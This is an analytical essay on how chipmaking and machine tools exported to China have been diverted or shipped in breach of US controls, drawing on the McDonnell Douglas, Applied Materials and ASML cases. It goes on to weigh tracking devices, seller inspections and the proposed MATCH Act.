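In 1994 the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing a plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. It sold some of the plant's machines to CATIC, a Chinese state company that bought equipment for both military and civil aviation. CATIC was to install them in a new machining centre in Beijing and make parts for 40 airliners that the two companies were producing together. GAO reconstructed what happened next in a November 1996 report.

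The sale covered 32 machines, 19 of which needed individual licences. Defense Department officials had two doubts that would also apply to a suspicious order from a fab. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the machines had more capacity than was needed to build 40 airliners, and the declared building did not exist yet. The Commerce Department skipped the pre-licence check because there was nothing to visit.

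McDonnell Douglas answered that it needed many of the machines whether it built one aircraft or a hundred. That was fair, since even a small production line may need one machine of each kind. But on 4 November 1994 the two companies agreed to build only 20 of the airliners in China, and eight days later the first machines were on their way there.

On 13 September, the day before Commerce issued the licences, the US embassy warned in a cable that CATIC had not decided where to put the centre and might choose an aircraft company in another city. Defense officials told GAO that they did not receive the cable.

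Commerce attached 14 conditions to the licences. CATIC had to keep the machines in one place until the centre was ready, and McDonnell Douglas had to tell the government where they were. The company's staff had the right to inspect them at any time, "wherever located". After installation, each machine was to have a meter recording its running time, though some officials had pointed out during the review that such a meter might not show what the machine had made.

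The last of the machines left for China on 18 February 1995. On 24 March, McDonnell Douglas officials carried out an inventory, as the licences required. They found six of the machines at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which was more than 1,000 km south of Beijing and made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles as well as civilian goods. The company had no part in the airliner programme. The rest of the machines were at two storage sites in the port city of Tianjin. McDonnell Douglas sent a written report to the Commerce and Defense departments on 4 April.

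The seller discovered the diversion by counting its machines, as a licence condition required. US officials would have struggled to do the same. Embassy staff did not visit Nanchang even after the discovery, because the Chinese government objected to post-shipment verifications.

The inventory was also easier than one in a working fab would be, because most of the machines were still in crates and nobody had to work out what they were making. The exception was a press that stretches sheet metal over a mould. When McDonnell Douglas officials visited Nanchang later that year, they found it uncrated in a new building that had no electricity. The building had been designed specifically for the press, which suggests that someone had planned to put it there. GAO concluded that the Chinese side had got no further with the installation because the diversion had come to light.

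### Sixteen months to move six machines

Responding to the diversion took much longer than discovering it. Six weeks after learning of it, Commerce suspended the licences for four machines that had not yet shipped and told McDonnell Douglas that the rest should go to a single site in Tianjin. In August the company instead asked to leave the six machines at Nanchang, where they would make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. Commerce refused, and in February 1996 it approved moving everything to the Shanghai factory that was assembling the airliners.

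The last pieces of the press reached Shanghai on 5 August 1996, more than 16 months after the inventory. The factory already had two presses and no plans to use a third, which supports the Defense Department's original suspicion that CATIC was buying more than the airliners required.

It was hard even to confirm that the other machines had arrived. An embassy official who visited Shanghai in April 1996 found them in more than 100 crates and could not inspect every crate, but did establish that they held parts of all the machines except the press.

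Commerce's enforcement office didn't open a formal investigation until November 1995, more than six months after the company's report and a month after the Defense Department had asked for one. The investigators concluded that three Chinese companies had "knowingly violated" the rules, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*. The Los Angeles enforcement office recommended temporarily cutting CATIC off from American exports. Headquarters refused, partly because such orders are meant to prevent an imminent violation rather than punish a past one.

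The Justice Department brought a 16-count indictment against McDonnell Douglas and CATIC, according to FreightWaves' *DOJ INDICTS MCDONNELL DOUGLAS, CATIC FOR ILLEGAL EXPORTS TO CHINA*. Commerce later fined McDonnell Douglas $2.12 million for false statements about how CATIC would use the machines, ending a six-year investigation. The fine was the largest allowed for the alleged violations, according to *McDonnell Douglas Fined for Violating Export Control Laws*, a summary of Commerce's press release.

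McDonnell Douglas was thus a much better source after the sale than before it. In August 1994 it assured the Defense Department that it had a firm contract for 40 aircraft, although in May it had agreed in principle to change it. At the time it needed the licences and had a programme worth about $1 billion to protect. Seven months later, its staff counted the machines and reported an embarrassing result within 11 days. A seller's physical count deserves more weight than its predictions of what a customer will do.

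### Applied Materials' Korean route to SMIC

The second investigation ended on 11 February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how the company supplied SMIC with ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how parts of it conduct electricity. Both mature and advanced production lines need them.

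Until September 2020, Applied Materials built the main modules of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC without a licence. It had begun planning another route that spring because it expected restrictions on some Chinese customers. It made its last direct unlicensed shipment on 21 September. Four days later, BIS sent the letter requiring licences for such sales to SMIC. The next day, a managing director at the Gloucester subsidiary told employees they needed to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea.

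The new route worked as follows:

1. SMIC placed an order, and workers in Gloucester partly built the modules.
2. Applied Materials shipped the unfinished modules to its South Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the parts needed to complete them.
3. Workers in South Korea finished and tested most of the modules.
4. The subsidiary shipped the modules to SMIC in China.
5. At the fab, installers combined them with an enclosure and a wafer-loading unit that had come from Singapore.

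Between 23 March 2021 and 3 June 2022, the company used this method to send SMIC the modules for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, bringing the total to 56 violations and about $126 million.

Applied Materials had set its export system to block shipments to SMIC automatically. Its trade compliance staff overrode the block if a shipment met their checklist for "substantial transformation", meaning that the work in South Korea had turned American goods into Korean ones. They relied heavily on the hours of labour done there. But substantial transformation is a concept from customs law and doesn't appear in the export control regulations. BIS held that the machines were still American because production for a SMIC order had begun in Massachusetts and almost all the parts came from there.

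Applied Materials (2026) attributed the violations to a misunderstanding of the regulations, and BIS used the same word in its settlement papers. The company applied for licences to ship the same kind of equipment directly from Gloucester, which is consistent with a sincere belief that the Korean route was legally different. It also had strong reasons to want that belief to be true, since it expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year if SMIC bought implanters elsewhere, and a manager warned in January 2021 that competitors were already offering SMIC immediate delivery.

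TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action. BIS said that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for the company.

BIS's order does not identify who first noticed the shipments. Much of its evidence is internal emails and other documents that Applied Materials handed over during the investigation. The company probably did not report itself, because BIS normally reduces penalties for companies that do, and this penalty was the legal maximum. The settlement came almost five years after the first shipment through Korea and three and a half years after the last attempt, and SMIC had use of the machines in the meantime.

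### Why the building did not matter for SMIC's implanters

These shipments were violations because SMIC and the subsidiaries that received the machines were on the Entity List. Sending the modules to SMIC without a licence was enough to break the rules, whichever building they ended up in. BIS did not allege that SMIC had moved an implanter, lied about its destination or lent it to another company. The machines went to the customer that had ordered them, so the case is not an example of a buyer diverting tools within a campus.

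A toolmaker's files can provide some indirect evidence of where its machines are installed. BIS was able to name the six SMIC subsidiaries, in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen, that received implanters after the listing. They included SMIC's South China company, which is known for its 7 nm lines. BIS also quoted a meeting at which SMIC's leaders said that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of its Beijing companies. Such files can therefore show which part of a chipmaker wants a machine and why. A customs record would show less, but even this information doesn't identify the building.

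The company also kept supplying SMIC affiliates that were not on the list. BIS mentioned those sales but charged none of them as violations. These are the sales for which a tool's location would matter, because an unlisted affiliate could lawfully receive a tool that its listed neighbour could not.

The settlement may later produce some evidence of where tools are installed. Applied Materials must audit its compliance for 2026 and 2027, covering exports of chipmaking equipment to China and transfers within the country, and send the results to BIS by 1 July 2027 and 1 July 2028. An auditor who compared each tool's delivery address with the place where engineers last serviced it could find machines that had moved. But the audits cover Applied Materials' conduct, not its customers', and the company cannot service tools in many of the fabs where a misplaced tool would matter most.

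### An EUV scanner said to be in China

On 18 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised concerns with ASML's leaders that one of its EUV machines had reached China. The controls bar these machines from the whole country, so the presence of one in any building there would point to a serious breach.

News reports and politicians described the concern differently, and the differences affect what would count as an answer. Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Reuters) that Lutnick was concerned a machine "may have reached China". Trivium China used a stronger headline, *US tells ASML it believes EUV tool has reached China* (2026). The title of a set of written questions in the Dutch parliament went further still, referring to an American accusation that ASML had sold EUV technology to China.

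ASML replied the next day that it had never sent China an EUV machine, or any parts or equipment made specially for one, according to Shah and colleagues. It also called the rumours "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation" (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

This directly answers the claim that ASML sold a machine to China, but it doesn't fully answer the claim that one got there, because a customer or dealer elsewhere could have passed on a machine or its parts. ASML is well placed to check that too, since it is the only company that sells EUV scanners commercially, has delivered only a few hundred, and maintains them with its own engineers. If it could match every serial number to a machine in a known fab outside China, it could rule out the diversion of a complete scanner. Parts would be harder to account for, especially those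 from machines dismantled after retirement.

The evidence behind Lutnick's concern is unclear. An intelligence source might have seen a real ASML machine, a collection of second-hand parts or a Chinese prototype, and these could be hard to tell apart from a brief description. Finished chips do not suggest that SMIC was using EUV in production, since TechInsights found in 2025 that the company had made its most advanced known processor without it. But examining chips on the market could miss a single machine in a research laboratory, which might never print a chip for sale.

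ASML had a commercial interest in denying the report, but a large listed company would also take a considerable legal risk by making a false statement about its shipments. A complete EUV scanner is about the size of a bus and travels in dozens of containers, and a buyer would have to install and run it without ASML's help. On the public evidence, it is therefore unlikely that a complete working machine reached China unnoticed, though it is much more plausible that some parts did.

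Dutch member of parliament Hoogeveen (2026), in the written questions *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, asked on 23 June whether the government had known of the allegation beforehand and whether Washington had shared any concrete information or evidence. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), confirmed in *Antwoorden van de minister van Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* that he knew of Bloomberg's report, but that is not evidence for or against the allegation.

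### Who noticed, and how long it took

| | McDonnell Douglas | Applied Materials | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged breach | Six machines sent to the wrong factory | Modules for 54 machines sent to listed companies without licences | A banned machine somewhere in China |
| Who noticed | The seller | Unclear | US officials raised it, but their source is unclear |
| Main evidence | A physical inventory | The seller's internal documents | Unclear |
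| Time to discovery | 34 days after the last shipment | Unclear | Unclear |
| Time to a penalty | About six years | Almost five years after the first shipment | No proven breach |
| Location in dispute | Which city | None | Which country |

In both the Nanchang and Applied Materials cases, the decisive evidence came from the seller. McDonnell Douglas reported what it had found, and Applied Materials gave investigators its documents. A post-shipment verification did not uncover the Nanchang diversion, and no such check appears in BIS's account of the Applied Materials case. BIS can demand an American company's emails and shipping files but has no comparable power over a Chinese fab's production records, so it is probably easier to prove that a seller broke the rules than that a buyer later moved a tool.

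The Nanchang case is the closest parallel to a fab that receives a tool in a warehouse and installs it in the wrong building. McDonnell Douglas caught the diversion quickly because it had a list of its machines, a duty to find them and a right to inspect them wherever they were. Few suppliers of mature fabs have such a duty. Checking the inventory would still have worked if the machines had only been moved to the building next door, provided the company's staff could go inside. It would have failed if the machines had stayed in the authorised building and processed parts brought over from Nanchang, much as a fab can send wafers across a bridge to tools in another building.

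### Why known cases do not give a rate of diversion

It is tempting to take the small number of known cases as a sign that diversion is rare. But the number of cases that come to light depends on two unknowns:

known diversions = tools × share diverted × share of diversions discovered and made public

Suppose Chinese fabs contain 10,000 tools that matter for fab-specific controls, and the public knows of three diversions. Those three cases could be consistent with very different rates of diversion.

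| Share of diversions that become known | Total diversions | Share of tools diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.03% |
| 10% | 30 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 300 | 3% |

Nobody outside government knows which row is closest to the truth, and officials may not know either. Three is also a generous count, because of the cases here, only McDonnell Douglas's involved a proven move to an unauthorised site, and it concerned aircraft tools more than 30 years ago.

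The rate within a single case is also a poor guide to how often tools are diverted. GAO's figures imply that 15 of the 19 licensed machines had shipped when McDonnell Douglas took its inventory. Six of those 15, or 40 per cent, were at Nanchang. That rate can't be applied to Chinese purchases of machine tools in general, since the case became well known because so many of the machines went astray.

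To estimate a real rate, inspectors would have to choose tools at random from a complete list and look for each one. If they picked 300 and found every one where it should be, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the tools on the list were misplaced, because:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

BIS's existing checks can't replace such a sample. BIS picks shipments that look risky, which should make the failure rate higher than it is for tools in general. Because of the 180-day limit on visits in China, the checks also miss later moves, which lowers the rate. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

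## Proposals for tracking devices, seller inspections and countrywide bans

To measure how often Chinese fabs install tools in the wrong place, inspectors would need a complete list of the machines and permission to look for each one. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed measures that would partly meet both needs. For equipment that China may still buy, it wanted BIS to require toolmakers to sell only to the final user, report their exports, inspect fabs routinely and fit location trackers to suitable machines. None of these measures appears to have become a general requirement. The committee also wanted to ban sales of far more equipment to the whole country, which would leave fewer machines to check.

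### Final users and export notices

Banning toolmakers from selling through middlemen would remove one opportunity to divert a tool before it reaches a fab. The toolmaker would contract directly with the fab and could refuse to deliver to a trading company's warehouse. This would help against firms such as GMC and Jicun, which BIS listed for acquiring American equipment for SMIC Northern. It would not stop an unlisted fab from buying a tool in its own name for a listed neighbour, because on paper the unlisted fab is the final user. Second-hand sales would also be hard to cover, since the original maker may not know about them.

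Export notices would give BIS information that no single toolmaker has. The committee modelled them on the notices that Wuhan Xinxin's suppliers already send. If a fab split an oversized order between several toolmakers, BIS could add up the notices for that address and spot the excess. It could also randomly select tools from the notices for inspection.

The notices would be only as accurate as the buyer's declaration, so BIS would need a second report after installation, stating the tool's building and serial number. It would also need staff or software to compare the notices, since its specialists still search shipping records largely by hand.

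Beijing would find it hard to stop an American company from reporting its own exports to Washington. But the Dutch and Japanese governments could object to ASML and Tokyo Electron doing the same, and BIS would then have to claim jurisdiction over those companies' machines to obtain the notices.

### Inspections by the company that sold the tool

The committee wants toolmakers to check that their customers use the equipment only for unrestricted production. This is much harder than confirming where a machine is, because an inspector would have to examine which batches of wafers went through the tool, what products they became and where they went next. If the records were honest, the inspector could also detect wafers that had crossed a bridge from a building used for advanced production.

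Toolmakers are better placed than BIS to check where tools are installed. Their engineers understand the machines and often visit anyway, and the 180-day limit does not apply to them. A sales contract could give them a right of inspection for the life of the tool. McDonnell Douglas had a similar right under its 1994 licences, and its staff used it to find the six machines at Nanchang.

A fab might still refuse to open its production records to a supplier that also serves its competitors. It could show the inspector edited logs, or run only 28 nm wafers during the visit. The toolmaker would also have a reason not to look closely, because it could lose the customer over a bad result. BIS could reduce that temptation by sending its own officers to repeat a sample of the inspections, but they would need Beijing's consent.

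Beijing could also block the company inspections. Its commerce ministry requires foreign officials to get permission for visits, and it could extend that rule to private inspectors working under an American mandate. A toolmaker could then refuse to sell to fabs that deny access, but it would lose those sales because of Beijing's decision rather than the customer's.

### Finding a machine under a steel roof

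Under the committee's tracking proposal, toolmakers would check locations continually but report them to BIS only when they suspected a violation. The committee did not specify a tracking technology, and the most familiar one, satellite positioning, works badly in a cleanroom.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and a building of steel and concrete can weaken them another thousandfold. Reflections from metal surfaces add to the error in the calculated position. Indoors, that error can reach tens of metres, which may be the distance between two fabs. A company could put an antenna on the roof and run a cable to the tool, but the receiver would then calculate the position of the antenna rather than the tool.

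The fab's computer network could also help show where a tool is installed. A tool could send its maker its serial number and the identities of its network switch and nearby machines. If an etcher registered in Building A began reporting a switch in Building B, the maker would have reason to investigate. But the fab runs the network, so it could give a switch in Building B the identity of the one in Building A, or make both buildings look like one network.

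Signal delays are harder to fake, because nothing travels through an optical fibre faster than light does, at about 200,000 km a second. A server can send the tool a question that only that tool can answer, and time the reply:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second / 2

A reply within one millisecond proves that the machine answering is no more than 100 km away, which helps rule out another country or a distant city. Reply times can't show which of two neighbouring buildings a tool is in, because moving it 100 metres further away adds only a millionth of a second to the round trip, less than the variation that ordinary network traffic can cause.

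A motion sensor avoids the problem by recording whether the tool has moved at all. It can run on a battery while the tool is disconnected, and it would be difficult to lift and crate a scanner without setting it off. Working out where the scanner went is much harder. The sensor measures acceleration, and a small constant error in that measurement grows with the square of the time:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

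If the sensor's acceleration reading is off by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the calculated position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A sensor this accurate could therefore prove that someone had moved the tool, but not whether it had gone to Building B or the other end of Building A.

A lock can make up for that weakness. When the sensor detects a move, the tool will not run until its maker resets it. In a secure version, the tool displays a random number, the maker signs it with a secret digital key to produce a code, and the tool checks the code before restarting. Old codes do not work because the number changes each time. The customer would have to defeat the lock to move the tool and keep using it without the maker knowing. But if the maker issues the code over the telephone, it still has only the customer's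 word for the new location, so it needs to send an engineer to check first.

| Method | Move to another city | Move to the next building | Advanced wafers brought to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Detects it if there is reception | Unreliable | No |
| Signal delay | Detects it if the distance is large enough | No | No |
| Network identity | Detects it unless the fab fakes the network | Detects it unless the fab fakes the network | No |
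| Motion sensor | Detects the move but not the destination | Detects the move but not the destination | No |
| Lock and engineer's visit | Yes, if the lock works | Yes, if the lock works | Only if the engineer also sees production records |

The most serious limitation, shown in the last column, is that none of these devices can detect advanced wafers that arrive over a bridge. A tracker that also counted exposures might show that the scanner was busier than its declared production required, but a fab running at full capacity on lawful chips would produce a similar count.

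### Relocation locks on Japanese machine tools

Japanese manufacturers already fit locks of this kind to machine tools, the computer-controlled lathes and milling machines that shape metal parts, because the most accurate models can help make missiles and nuclear equipment. DMG Mori, one of the largest manufacturers, warns in its catalogues that a machine with a relocation detector will not run after a move until the company has verified that the move is legitimate. The company also reserves the right to refuse a restart that might breach export controls.

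These terms are good evidence that manufacturers can sell expensive industrial equipment with a lock and that customers will accept it, but not that the locks prevent diversion. There appears to be no public count of how many unauthorised moves the detectors have caught, how many false alarms they have raised, or how many buyers have bypassed them.

The experience may also not fully apply to fabs. A detector designed to stop a lathe from disappearing to another country does not have to distinguish between two rooms on one campus, as a detector in a fab might. False alarms could also cause very costly unplanned downtime. On the other hand, a fab that broke the lock on an immersion scanner would risk losing the maker's support, a loss that matters much less for simpler tools.

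Some Chinese fabs might try to bypass a lock built into their scanners. They already use independent engineers to upgrade ASML scanners, so a lock that relied on one replaceable circuit board would not last long. A stronger design would spread the lock's check across several parts that the scanner cannot run without.

Beijing could instead tell its chipmakers not to buy locked machines. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing US lawmakers' calls for exported AI chips to include tracking. A scanner that its foreign maker can refuse to restart would surely attract the same suspicion.

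A rule requiring trackers in new exports would also leave out the scanners China already has. Engineers could add trackers to those during service visits, but only if the fab agreed.

### From unverifiable use to countrywide rules

Patel and colleagues think the effort is misdirected. They advise governments to assume that "end-use cannot be controlled once equipment is in country" and to treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable. If they are right, allowing one fab to buy a tool in effect allows all of them to have it, and BIS should decide which tools China as a whole may have.

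One remedy that Patel and colleagues discuss would still apply only to restricted companies. BIS could claim jurisdiction over foreign tools going to those companies if the tools have any American content, instead of more than a quarter. ASML and Tokyo Electron would then need a US licence to supply a listed fab. By itself, however, this change would still let an unlisted fab across the street buy the same machine. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that it would cause serious diplomatic friction.

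McGuire supports countrywide controls mainly for a different reason. He told Congress that China builds fabs too quickly, and their ownership is too complicated, for measures aimed at named companies to keep up. He thinks only broad restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production would be reliable. A perfect tracking device would considerably weaken the argument that use cannot be controlled, at least where the concern is that tools will be moved. It would weaken McGuire's argument less, because knowing that a scanner is in Building A does not reveal who actually controls the building.

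The House Select Committee on the CCP suggested the broadest controls, covering every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, along with general-purpose tools, such as the 1980i, that BIS has so far restricted only for certain fabs. Wafer size is a simple test. Companies can design a tool to fall just outside a technical limit, as the committee pointed out, but they cannot make advanced chips on a commercial line without 300 mm equipment. However, the test would also restrict tools for less advanced chips, since fabs use 300 mm wafers for chips at around 90 nm and below. The trackers that the committee proposed would then be of little use, because most of the tools still on sale would be ones that an advanced fab does not need.

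Doubts about verification do not justify a ban on their own. Suppose a ban would stop every sale of a certain tool, and buyers would otherwise divert a share *d* of them. If *H* is the harm done by a diverted tool and *B* is the benefit of a lawful one, the ban does more good than harm when:

*H* / *B* > (1 − *d*) / *d*

If buyers divert 5 per cent of the tools, the harm from each diverted tool has to be more than 19 times the benefit of a lawful sale. If they divert 20 per cent, the threshold falls to four times. There is no public estimate of *d*, the share of tools diverted, that could settle which case applies.

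The committee and McGuire can partly avoid this calculation because they also object to what mature fabs do lawfully. The committee wants to restrict equipment for making chips up to 40 nm, which it considers important to modern weapons, and McGuire fears that China will dominate mature chipmaking. The rate of diversion hardly matters to anyone who shares these concerns, because they see little benefit in lawful sales. But anyone who accepts the original aim of sparing mature production would need much better evidence of diversion than has been published to support such restrictions.

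### What the MATCH Act would change

Republican senator Pete Ricketts is leading the effort to pass the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would put part of the countrywide approach into law. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), allied governments would have 150 days to match American controls. If they did not, Washington could apply its own rules to their companies' equipment. *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026) adds that the bill would affect ASML's immersion scanners and could reach spare parts and service for machines already delivered.

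A countrywide ban on new immersion scanners would make them much easier to police. At present, a photograph of a 1980i in a Chinese cleanroom does not prove a violation until someone establishes which building it is in and what that building makes. Under a ban, a serial number showing that the scanner left the factory after the ban began would be enough, wherever in China it was found. Most checks would move to places from which scanners might be diverted to China, such as dealers' warehouses and fabs in third countries, where American officers generally have far more freedom to inspect.

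A countrywide ban would not make scanners already in China easier to check. Their owners could still move them to an advanced building or use them for advanced wafers, and would have more reason to do so once they could not buy new ones. Where a tool is installed would still matter for any tool the ban did not cover.

The effect on servicing is less certain. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes a bill that would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, while 葉 refers more cautiously to restrictions on maintenance. A countrywide ban would spare officials from deciding which fabs are advanced before allowing a repair, but it would also take engineers out of fabs that really make only mature chips.

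A service ban would make spare parts more important as evidence. An immersion scanner cannot run for long without replacement parts, so a hidden supply of light-source modules would suggest that someone was keeping banned or unsupported machines running. But parts are much easier to smuggle than scanners, and inspectors who find a module in a dealer's warehouse cannot tell from it which machine it was meant for.

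### Lost sales and Chinese replacements

ASML has the most obvious reason to object. According to IO+, up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. JPMorgan estimates that ASML would lose 10 per cent of its 2028 revenue, as reported by 葉. China now provides about 20 per cent of ASML's sales, so if that share held until 2028, the company would lose roughly half of its Chinese business.

Patel and colleagues think such warnings are exaggerated. They point out that American toolmakers had two of their best years after the October 2022 controls. Applied Materials said the rules had shut it out of more than 10 per cent of the Chinese market, yet it grew faster than the overall equipment industry in 2023. Lam lost its largest Chinese customer and recovered within about a year.

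This is good evidence against claims that the existing controls would ruin the industry. It is much weaker evidence about a countrywide ban, because the toolmakers recovered largely by selling more to other Chinese customers. Patel and colleagues themselves say that China was the main reason the companies' margins rose. The Applied Materials finance chief made a more relevant point in 2023, saying that equipment barred from China would go to fabs elsewhere. That is plausible when demand for chips is strong, because chipmakers outside China then need the extra capacity. In a downturn, sales elsewhere would be a poor substitute for Chinese orders.

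American companies also object that rules binding only them would send their customers to Japanese or Dutch competitors. Patel and colleagues accept this argument for advanced tools with few suppliers. For example, only Lam and Tokyo Electron can make the very cold etchers needed for the newest NAND, so a ban on Lam alone would give the market to Tokyo Electron. The MATCH Act is designed to prevent that by covering both companies.

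A countrywide ban would not prevent Chinese toolmakers from taking the sales that foreign suppliers lose. ASML has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up Chinese toolmakers' development, according to 快科技. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that a wide ban would slow Chinese toolmakers down by forcing them to replace everything at once. If only a few kinds of tool are off limits, it says, Chinese companies can concentrate on replacing those while fabs keep buying everything else abroad. The committee also wants to restrict the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy from abroad, and its argument would be much less convincing without that restriction.

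Both sides have a point, and the available figures are not enough to settle the dispute. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, but state subsidies also rose over that period, so the controls may not have been the cause. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips. That estimate may already be out of date, because by July 2026 a Chinese company had reportedly begun producing its own immersion scanners (China Daily, *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough*, 2026), although these may not match ASML's. When a fab switches to Chinese tools, foreign trackers, licences and service records also no longer cover that part of its production.

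### Allied objections and the loss of access

The Dutch government's main objection is that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government called the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has likewise said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. This objection would stand even if verification were impossible, because a government can accept the case for a countrywide ban and still insist on imposing the ban itself.

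A service ban would also deprive outsiders of what ASML's engineers can see, particularly at mature fabs, but this loss has played little part in the public dispute. ASML can't easily raise it because the company has denied ever offering to report on its customers. American officials could consider the loss in private, since they would know whether service records had ever helped them.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

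The MATCH Act had not become law by 9 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They had been trying this since at least July, when Beijing denounced the planned curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export control bills to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

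The Dutch campaigned against the Match Act into December. In late November their parliament asked Congress not to pass the bill in its current form, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026), and on 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that the cabinet would write to Congress too. Trade minister Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. By then the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had said that the bill was too broad, needed amending and might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

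House Republicans published the text of the defence bill as he was leaving for those talks. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report on the text by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, describes new limits on exports of AI chips to China but does not mention chipmaking tools. This omission is only a hint that negotiators had left out the MATCH Act.
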